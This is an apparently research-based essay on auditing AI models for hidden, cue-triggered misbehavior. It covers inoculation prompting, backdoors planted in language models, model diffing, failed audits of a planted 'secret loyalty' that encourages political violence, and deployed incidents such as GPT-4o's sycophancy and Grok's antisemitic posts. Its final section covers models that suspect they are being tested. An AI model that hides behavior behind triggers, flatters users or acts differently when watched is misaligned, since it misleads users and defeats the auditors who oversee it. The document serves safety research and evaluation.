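Sometimes developers can't remove the bad examples because they also teach something useful. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to behave badly, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training examples and leave it out when customers use the model. The instruction explains the bad answers, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves by default. Anthropic has used the method in training Claude, its family of models, and reported that it reduced one kind of emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

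Inoculation tends to tie the behavior to the instruction rather than prevent the model from learning it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reported that models inoculated against insecure code appeared aligned by default but became misaligned under the system prompt "You write insecure code". The prompt "You write secure code" had a similar effect.

Dubiński and colleagues found cues that were even harder to predict. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and a small set of questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, each with a distinctive formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when that formatting was present. They then trained ten models with an added inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave the name Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation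 prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and it was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

When the inoculation prompt was instead about answering like a well-known person from the 20th century, only that prompt and some close paraphrases brought the persona back. An auditor who knows that a developer used inoculation therefore knows roughly which prompts to try, but not how far from the original wording to search.

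Anthropic's result may be better partly because its models learned from answers they had generated themselves and because those answers included written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tried to imitate both features in a simpler setting, training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt.

Under the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's replies to the eight unrelated questions were misaligned when it had learned from its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. When it had learned from its own, prompts with similar wording no longer had any effect. Learning from its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

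Training on answers from a model that reasoned first also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on another model's plain answers, and 3.1% of the time after training on answers that included the reasoning. When the other model reasoned before answering but the researchers deleted the reasoning from the training data, the rate was 6.3%. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from something other than the text of the reasoning.

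### Attempts to remove the cue

Several groups have since modified inoculation. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the instruction that asks for the unwanted trait with a small add-on network that already has the trait and is used only during training. The basic version produced fewer and much weaker accidental cues than inoculation prompting, but the model also learned less of what it was supposed to learn.

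Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, keep the inoculation prompt but leave it off a small set of clean training examples, which they repeat often and pair with varied ordinary prompts. In all six of their test cases, the unwanted trait appeared less under prompts that didn't ask for it, though it still appeared under the inoculation prompt. In one extension, they tie the trait to that prompt plus a password, and a developer could delete the password from customers' requests. This may protect customers, but for an auditor who doesn't have the password, the model is very like a sleeper agent.

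Moving the method to an earlier stage of training doesn't remove the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word in place of an ordinary instruction. On its main test, the misalignment score rose from 0.21 with the default prompt to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine. Prompts that negated the inoculation instruction also often triggered misbehavior.

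*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) offers an explanation for why diluting bad training data with safe data leaves behind a cue for misbehavior. If a model learns from bad security advice mixed with safe general conversations, every bad answer follows a prompt about security and none of the safe ones do. The model can therefore learn "misbehave when security comes up" instead of the narrower "give bad advice when someone asks for security advice".

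Their remedy is to break the correlation by copying a sentence of background from the training prompts, such as a user's description of their situation, and attaching it to an unrelated request with a safe answer. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with three kinds of bad advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when a general question followed one sentence about the topic. Every row uses the same amount of added safe data.

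| Added safe data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half the requests, each included twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half, plus copies with everyday background | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half, plus copies with background from the bad data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

General safe requests had already reduced misaligned answers to between 1.9% and 5.6% when the topic sentence was absent, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the problem. Everyday background produces most of the improvement, which is useful because a developer may not know which examples are bad. But the experiments cover only one small model, and a rate of 12.8% is still high.

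### What this means for one model and for several

Training a steerable model somewhat resembles these experiments if the weights are part of the prompt, because the line that states them can act as a cue for misbehavior. Suppose the humor scorer gives high scores to jokes about overdoses. A humor specialist trained with it would make such jokes all the time, and ordinary tests would probably find them. A steerable model trained with the same scorer might make them only when the prompt gives humor a high weight.

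But this cue is disclosed, and an auditor can test each setting. Text that merely resembles the setting is a greater worry. If "Never adopt any unexpected characters" can bring out an unexpected character, then a customer who writes "please don't be funny" might get some of the high-humor behavior at a low-humor setting. This is speculation, because none of the models in these experiments had a preference control.

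Training with randomly drawn weights may also help. Lee and colleagues draw the weights independently of the question, so the same topic can appear under many settings that reward different answers. Like the copied sentences of Mai and Kaczér, this should make it harder for the model to use the topic as a proxy for the setting. It does not prevent bad answers that the scorers reward at every setting whenever a certain topic comes up.

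The models that did develop hidden cues were all single models with no steering control, like the members of a fixed set. Five separately trained assistants could have five different cues, such as fish for one and Python for another. If an auditor has a list of 100 possible cues and runs 12 tests for each, five fixed models require 6,000 tests. Testing a steerable model at all 66 settings of the three-objective grid requires 79,200. But if a cue works at every setting of the steerable model, 1,200 tests at one setting will find it. Finding one fixed model's cue may reveal nothing about the other four.

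### How often audits find such behavior

Sheshadri and colleagues come closest to comparing behavior that appears in ordinary replies with behavior that needs a cue. They had a language model investigate their 56 altered models and counted a run as a success if one of its ten final guesses described the planted behavior. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which appear in ordinary replies, but rarely found a model that gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally.

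A tool that made the altered model write the user's side of the conversation solved this case in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed its cue.

Yet a behavior that needs a cue isn't always hard to find. In 60 of 64 runs using ordinary chat, the investigator identified a model that withheld information from users who might harm animals. It succeeded in only 17 of 64 runs with a model that agreed with users' mistakes. The chance that an auditor happens on the right situation seems to matter more than whether the behavior needs one. The training method also matters. Averaged over the investigator's tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of altered model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviors.

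Narrower cues can hide misbehavior from an audit completely. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage political violence when a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. The behavior appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition. Auditors using five standard questioning techniques never detected it without knowing which politician to ask about, even when they knew what kind of user triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked much better. A language model that read samples of the data could pick out the harmful conversations, though less precisely when they were rare.

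Auditors can also raise false alarms. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that inserted security holes into code when it inferred that it was working with other AI agents. An automated auditor reported a hidden policy in all ten runs on this model, but also in nine of ten runs on a clean one. The results differed in whether the auditor named the right cue, which it did in nine runs on the altered model and none on the clean one. The auditor had the advantage of seeing samples with and without the cue side by side.

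Auditors can look for a hidden behavior without knowing its cue. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from clean ones. The researchers then briefly trained both the misbehaving and the clean models on open examples of the suspected behavior, updating only about 5% of the parameters, and the models that already had the behavior learned it faster. The auditor still has to guess the behavior, and the paper doesn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) doesn't require knowing the cue or the behavior, because it compares the model's internal signals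 with those of a clean reference model.

None of these audits compares how often auditors find a behavior that is always present in one copy of a model with how often they find the same behavior when it depends on a cue in another copy. Lamerton and Roger's experiment allows a partial comparison. They trained one model without the examples that taught the others when not to act, and it misbehaved in 22% of conversations with users who should not have triggered the behavior, compared with 1.5% for a model of the same size trained with those examples. The questioning techniques still found nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name. With the name, they succeeded in about 8 of 150 attempts on the less selective model and 5 of 150 on the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

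## Looking inside: comparing models with each other and a model with itself

An auditor who can't guess which cue sets off a hidden behavior can instead study what training changed, which researchers call model diffing. If a developer trains five assistants from one base model, the auditor can subtract the base model's parameters, internal signals, or next-word probabilities from each assistant's and study the difference.

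A fixed set suits this method because each member has only one preference. Any difference between the humor specialist and the base came from humor training, including differences the developer didn't intend. The auditor can also subtract one specialist from another, but any fault they share, such as refusing questions about yogurt, cancels out along with the base.

### Subtracting parameters, signals and probabilities

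Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract parameters. For a matrix W in one of the model's layers, they compute ΔW = W_tuned − W_base and split the difference into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern v in its input by adding one direction u to the model's activations, with strength σ. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. They record how closely the model's activations align with these directions in ordinary conversations, then flag any input whose alignment falls outside the usual range.

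In nine setups with models that drop their refusals when a secret phrase appears, this method flagged 93% to 100% of the uses of the phrase on first sight, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. It catches the phrase only when somebody uses it, so it suits monitoring better than approval before release. But an auditor can study the directions in advance by looking at the prompts that activate each one most. In three public chat models, this revealed a training focus on math problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

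In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) feed 10,000 random web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning. They record the activations (internal signals) at a middle layer for the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), average the difference between the two versions at each position, and translate it into words. They also add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, like a steering vector, while the model answers unrelated requests. With the difference added, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke by writing about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

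To measure how much this helps, they gave the results to a language model acting as an investigator, which could also ask both models five questions. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the models' outputs, specifically the logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a text x and a possible next token t, they compute

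Δ(t, x) = logit_tuned(t, x) − logit_base(t, x).

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each position they note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token appears in these lists. A model trained on false facts about baking may raise the score of "cake" in texts on any subject, though usually by too little for the word to appear in an answer.

Their hardest test was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer, which had also learned to hide them. The most boosted tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that reward models favor recipes containing it. However, Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and an auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model does with it. The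 results also depend on the choice of texts. Color words, which exposed a belief about answers in Spanish, were among the most boosted tokens only when the texts were Spanish or multilingual.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the two models' probabilities to make the fine-tuned model write about what it learned. They choose each next token with a score that exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning:

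log score = (1 + β) log p_tuned − β log p_base.

With β = 1, the score is p_tuned²/p_base. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of "cake" from 0.1% to 2% and left "the" at 10%. The scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so "cake" goes from a fifth as likely as "the" to four times as likely. From openings as vague as "The" or "In", this method recovered at least two specific planted facts from 16 of 20 models. It took 17 seconds per model, compared with 48 minutes for Minder and colleagues' method.

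It also revealed something nobody had planted. Models trained on unrelated subjects kept mentioning Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert. The language model that wrote their training documents had invented her again and again. An auditor would want to find unintended effects of training like this one.

### Diluting the training data

Most of these results come from narrow training, where every example concerns the same subject. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If all the examples are about baking, a model can do slightly better on them by leaning toward baking all the time. When the researchers added one ordinary web text for every training example, no investigator averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

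A humor specialist trained on thousands of varied questions may be closer to a chat model than to the baking models, so an auditor of a fixed set shouldn't expect a 91% success rate.

When ordinary texts were mixed into the training data, up to two per training example, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every ratio, and investigators who had its results scored higher. Diff Mining can use small changes in the scores of unlikely words, while the activation method needs a strong signal. But this comparison covered only one small model and one subject, baking.

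### Finding planted behavior

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin ran all three kinds of diffing on the same models. They tested five behaviors, each tied to a cue, that had been planted in a Qwen model with four billion parameters. One model brought up whales when the prompt contained a code word, and another criticized Elon Musk whenever the prompt was about him. Each method ranked up to about 72,600 words, and it did well if words for the planted behavior came near the top.

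The best method subtracts parameters, as Zhong and Raghunathan do. Before translating a direction into words, it estimates how the model's later layers would transform that direction. Its first ten words included a relevant one in 11 of 12 tests, and in the other test, on one version of the Musk model, the first relevant word came twentieth.

The table gives the rank of the first whale-related word in three models that all have the whale behavior.

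| What the method subtracts | Original model | Model with little trace in ordinary text | Model that stores the change differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, best translation | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Parameters, simple translation | 28 | 17 | 2,032 |
| Internal signals | 131 | 13,983 | 131 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

Comparing signals or outputs fails if the behavior leaves no trace when its cue is absent. Comparing parameters fails if the change is in a place or form the method can't detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both types of method.

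For each behavior, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the cue, but with only normal answers. In one version of a model that drops its refusals on cue, the best method seemed to succeed because it ranked words such as "illegal" near the top, but it ranked them just as high in the control. The ranking reflected the effect of fine-tuning on refusals, which was present in both models. A separate method for finding cues ranked the correct one first or second for three of the five behaviors, but also ranked it high in the controls. An auditor therefore has to try each suspected cue on the model.

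Nobody has tested how well the best method works when planted examples are only a small share of the training data. In the tests so far, they made up 20% to 50%. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that in a large, mostly legitimate training run, the strongest directions would mainly describe the legitimate data.

### One model at two settings

A steerable model allows a comparison that a fixed set doesn't. The auditor can give the same network the same question x under two settings, u and v, and subtract the activations:

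d(x) = h(x, v) − h(x, u).

Two specialist models come from separate training runs, which can differ in more than the preference, such as in the order of the examples. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even with a single fine-tuned model, it is hard to establish that a difference came from the fine-tuning. When one steerable network is given the same question at two settings, any difference must come from the setting.

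An auditor could average d(x) over many questions to learn what the setting usually changes, then look for questions where the change is unusual. Suppose more humor shifts the signals in much the same way for questions about wasps, taxes and holidays, but also weakens the refusal direction for questions about overdoses. The auditor would then know to test overdose questions at high humor. The auditor could also step through the range of settings and test more closely spaced settings wherever the signals change abruptly.

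This comparison has its own problems. In the prompt-based design, "80% harmless" and "20% harmless" are different texts, so the activations would differ even if the numbers had no effect on the model's answers. An auditor can estimate this effect by comparing "80% harmless, 20% helpful" with "20% helpful, 80% harmless", which express the same preference in a different order. The model also reads its own answer as it writes, so once the two answers diverge, it is reading different text. To avoid this, the auditor should feed it the same finished answer under both settings. Finally, a fault that is present at every setting cancels out, so the comparison would miss it.

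Subtracting parameters across settings is less useful. In the prompt-based design, the difference is zero. If the model instead averages three copies of its parameters in the customer's proportions, moving from u to v changes them by

(v₁ − u₁)θ₁ + (v₂ − u₂)θ₂ + (v₃ − u₃)θ₃.

Both sets of weights sum to one, so these coefficients sum to zero, and the difference between any two models in the triangle is a combination of θ₂ − θ₁ and θ₃ − θ₁. These two differences don't determine how those models behave, because behavior isn't linear in the parameters.

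No published study seems to have audited a model by comparing its internal signals at different preference weights, so the case for comparing a model with itself still rests on argument. A few studies have made similar comparisons between instructions. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a sentence while instructed to think, or not to think, about an unrelated concept. The strength of the concept in the model's activations depended on the instruction. Comparing a model's activations across settings might therefore reveal effects that don't appear in its text.

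*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measures how much 20 system prompts change the activations at each layer in 17 models. A prompt that removed restrictions produced almost the same pattern across layers as prompts that asked for safety, with a correlation of 0.997. An auditor who measured only the size of the change at each layer could therefore confuse a setting that loosens safety with one that tightens it. A possible remedy is to translate the activation differences into sentences, which *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores both for two inputs to one model and for one input to two models.

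Sheshadri and colleagues come closest to using such a comparison in an audit. The tools they gave their investigator included steering vectors, which are made by this kind of subtraction. Vectors made from honest and dishonest answers lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Vectors made from openings that invite a confession beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. The three best tools reached success rates of 52% to 58%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and needed no access to the audited model's internals.

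Auditors can also compare only one model's answers in different contexts. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* recommends giving the model matched tasks in each context and measuring how its behavior differs. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) sets up an audit of one Mistral model under 100 system prompts, half of which contain a sentence that biases its advice toward things like natural remedies. Either design could use preference weights instead of system prompts.

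### When behavioral tests and interventions disagree

Most of the methods above only observe a model. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, June 2026) shows that a model can look safe to an observer and still be very easy to push into harmful behavior. Altered versions of three small, safety-trained models refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) gave the altered and original versions nearly identical scores.

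The researchers then made small changes to the activations at one layer, searching for changes that would lead to a harmful answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Original, untouched | Altered, untouched | Original, pushed | Altered, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0% | 0% | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2% | 0% | 9% | 86% |
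| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 13% | 5% | 48% | 82% |

Random changes of the same size led to harmful answers on at most 12% of requests, so the altered models were not simply fragile. When trained on harmful examples, the altered models answered 80% of harmful requests after five training steps, while the original models took 10 to 25 steps to reach that rate.

Access to internals isn't enough to catch this, since the probe had it and missed the difference. The probe read the answers, but the altered models looked different at the last token of the request, where their middle layers resembled those of an openly harmful model. An auditor who compared the altered model with its original at that token might have noticed the difference, but would have needed the harmful model as a reference to interpret it.

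The researchers created the gap in these models on purpose, which proves that it can exist but not that it is common. They found no large gap in four released safety-trained models. The clearest sign of a gap was in the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which answered 16 of 60 harmful requests when pushed in a harmful direction and 8 when pushed in a random one.

If customers can add steering vectors, because the product allows it or the developer published the parameters, tests without steering don't cover the effects of those vectors. Customers who can't change activations might still reach the same weakness through text. On Llama, an automated search for prompts succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful requests against the altered model and 16% against the original.

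### What access each comparison needs

An auditor can compare two models using only their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that collects both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model lists the differences for each prompt, and the method groups them into statements of the form "Model A does X more". The other comparisons in this section need more access to the models.

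| Comparison | Access to the audited model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter differences | Parameters | Base model |
| Activation differences | Activations | Base model |
| Diff Mining | Scores for possible next tokens | Base model that uses the same tokens |
| Differences between answers | Answers | Any other model |
| One model at two settings | Activations, token scores or answers | None |
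| Pushing the activations | Ability to change activations | None, but the original helps as a reference |

Detection is less reliable without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the tuned parameters alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. But the base can be an earlier version than the one that was fine-tuned. Minder and colleagues did about as well when they compared fine-tuned chat models with the versions from before chat training.

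An auditor can apply all of these methods to a steerable model, since it also has a base, but the result mixes everything the model learned. If training draws the weights for three objectives uniformly from all combinations that sum to 1, humor gets more than 80% of the weight in only 0.2² = 4% of the examples. If examples with other preferences dilute the traces of high-humor behavior the way ordinary text does, the auditor could miss them.

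Some evidence suggests that auditors can separate such mixtures. Kocher and colleagues grouped tokens whose scores rose in the same contexts, which mostly separated baking words from coding words in a model trained on both. One "Cake" token was grouped with the coding words. Brzozowski and colleagues identified all four datasets in a model trained on a mixture of them.

The control setting offers another way to separate the behaviors. The auditor can put the same line of weights in the prompts of both the steerable model and its base, subtract the base at each setting, and then subtract the results:

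[h_tuned(x, v) − h_base(x, v)] − [h_tuned(x, u) − h_base(x, u)].

The two brackets show what training changed at each setting, including faults that appear at both. Subtracting one from the other shows which changes vary with the control. The subtraction also removes part of the effect of having different numbers in the input, because the base model receives the same numbers.

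## What deployed systems show

Two failures in 2025 roughly match the two arrangements. In April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a retrained version of GPT-4o that flattered them and agreed with them too readily. This resembles adding a new model to a fixed set. In July, xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok without changing the underlying model, and Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on the social network X. This resembles a steerable model at a bad setting, although only xAI could change that setting.

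### A retrained model that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. Several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

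An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With all the weight on the main signal, the candid reply wins by 0.80 to 0.60. Moving 15 percentage points of weight to user approval leaves the candid reply ahead, at 0.725 to 0.645. Moving another 15 puts the flattering reply ahead, at 0.69 to 0.65. An auditor who tested each change separately would approve both. So a fixed model also has something like preference weights, but the developer sets them before training and customers never see them.

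OpenAI's automated tests of the update, which covered areas including mathematics, coding and personality, generally showed good results. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

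The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a scorer not used in training exposed the yogurt refusals. OpenAI's closest equivalent to an independent scorer was its experts, and the company overruled them.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage and user feedback. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Although the update had retrained the model, the quickest fix was to change its instructions.

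### New instructions for the same model

The Grok episode began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, when xAI updated code upstream of the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update restored outdated instructions. One of them, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, which meant answering an extremist post with an extremist reply. In some cases, Grok also brought up the Nazis when nobody had asked about them.

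xAI's explanation mentions no tests before the change went live, so outsiders can't tell whether a test missed the problem or nobody ran one. The company froze Grok's account on Tuesday evening, though people could still talk to the chatbot privately. It traced the behavior to a few lines of the instructions, removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as Wccftech quotes it. That is right about what changed, but the model still wrote the posts. A model that refused to produce antisemitic content under any instructions would not have failed this way. Testing Grok only under its previous instructions could not have established whether it was such a model.

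| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The model's parameters | The instructions |
| Tests the company described | Automated tests, expert trials, safety evaluations, A/B test | None |
| Time until the main repair | About four days | 16 hours |
| Repair | New system prompt, then the earlier model | Removal of the old instructions |

These cases can't show which arrangement fails more often, because that would require knowing how many changes of each kind companies make. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update was one of the five and the other four were fine, the failure rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. xAI gave no comparable count of changes to Grok's instructions. Grok had failed before, in May 2025, when it made false claims about hate crimes against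 white South Africans, and xAI blamed an employee who had bypassed its code review. But Grok's faults may be more likely to be noticed, because it posts in public, where thousands of people can see them, while most ChatGPT conversations are private.

### What customers can set

Changing a model's system prompt can hide a fault without removing it from the model. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4 often looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI told Grok in the system prompt not to do this, and said it was working on a fix to the model itself. In June 2026, Anthropic found that its new Claude model had become worse in some ways at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this largely by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. Businesses that build products on the same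 model write their own system prompts, which may not include that fix, and an auditor who tested only claude.ai would not find out whether the fault remained in those products.

Users have also gained controls. A few days after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". By the end of 2025, ChatGPT users could choose a preset personality, such as friendly or cynical, and turn traits such as warmth up or down.

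Another common control is reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Claude Opus 5 has five levels, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises businesses on choosing an effort level for that newer model and on writing rules about when it needs a person's approval. It also covers instructions written for earlier models, because Fable 5.2 behaves differently in some respects. A system prompt that worked well with an older model therefore needs retesting with the new one.

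Combining these controls multiplies the number of settings to audit. Suppose a product offers eight personalities, three levels for each of four traits, and five levels of effort. That makes 8 × 3⁴ × 5 = 3,240 settings. At 2,995 tests per setting, an auditor would need about 9.7 million tests, not counting any that vary the system prompt.

Customers don't control some settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes training that lets OpenAI make the model more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The model also applies stricter rules to users OpenAI knows or predicts are under 18. An auditor with an ordinary adult account would see neither behavior, and a mistaken age prediction would give a customer the wrong setting without anyone choosing it.

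### Separate versions for restricted uses

For some uses, companies release a separate version and limit who can use it. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a model for finding and fixing software security flaws, with its own system card. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. To use it, an organization must belong to OpenAI's highest cybersecurity access program and get a further approval, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026).

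A cybersecurity version of a model can behave very differently from the general one. In an internal evaluation, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. A steerable model with a "cyber" control covering the same range would also need tests at intermediate settings, which two separate models don't have.

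But a fixed set keeps growing and changing. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists eight recent safety documents, each about a particular model or product, including GPT-6 Cyber, the life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind-6, and updates to the general models Sol and Luna. By November 17, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had announced new versions of two general models. Each time all five fixed assistants were updated, they would need another 23,000 tests in total.

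Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations have to apply for Mythos. A customer with access to both can, in effect, switch one model between two settings.

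Anthropic can reuse test results when two configurations share one model. For version 5, it assessed the alignment of Mythos and expected Fable's to be similar because the model was the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 also describes two configurations of one model, with the standard safety evaluations run on Mythos.

For harmful answers, there is a good argument for this. If Fable's safeguards only ever replace an answer with a refusal, then every harmful answer from Fable is one that Mythos would have given too. Mythos's harm rate is then a ceiling for Fable's:

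h_Fable ≤ h_Mythos.

The argument reverses for needless refusals, since the safeguards can only add to them. It also fails if a safeguard passes the request to another model instead of refusing. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* mentions that Anthropic's Opus models have served as a fallback for its premium models. A fallback model's answer can have faults that Mythos doesn't have, so the auditor would have to test that model too.

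### Which configurations the safety tests cover

System cards mostly distinguish configurations by their safeguards. OpenAI uses "system-level safeguards" to mean protections outside the model, such as classifiers that detect and block harmful requests. The table lists what some of the published tests covered. GPT-5.5 Pro is a setting of GPT-5.5 that uses more computing power, and its entry comes from the blog 4o4-ai's summary of OpenAI's system card.

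| Tests | Configuration |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: difficult prompts, jailbreaks | The model without system-level safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra: ambiguous conversations about self-harm and violence | Also with a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations |
| GPT-6 Astra: users under 18 | With the protections for minors |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Separate tests only in certain cases |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5: alignment | Mythos 5, with similar results expected for Fable 5 |

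Separately released models can get a fuller set of tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the variant GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on jailbreaks, health advice, hallucinations, alignment and other topics. None of the tests in the table compares personalities, although a friendly ChatGPT might well be more sycophantic than a cynical one. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

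SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation of several versions of the model with different safeguards, shows how much can depend on the configuration. In one test, the model received requests to help get around the screening that companies use to stop customers from ordering dangerous DNA.

| Configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Three versions with production safeguards | 100% |
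| Early version, biological classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biological classifiers off | 100% |
| Version with no biological safeguards | 0% |

An auditor who tested only the production versions would have seen them refuse every request. SecureBio found that the classifiers were responsible for nearly all of these refusals, since the early model rarely refused without them. Comparable early versions of previous models had refused every request. The model's own refusals matter because an attacker may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied new versions on November 6, before the public release on November 17.

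Capability scores also depend on the configuration. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* warns that differences in safeguards, reasoning effort and the software that runs the model on a test make companies' published scores hard to compare. For example, some of the Claude scores in OpenAI's cybersecurity comparisons came from Mythos, but the general public can use only Fable. An auditor who tested a model in a weak setup could underestimate its dangerous capabilities.

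Evaluators can also get their own configuration wrong. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the original run.

### Models that suspect a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found signs in 41.1% of samples that GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, suspected it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests.

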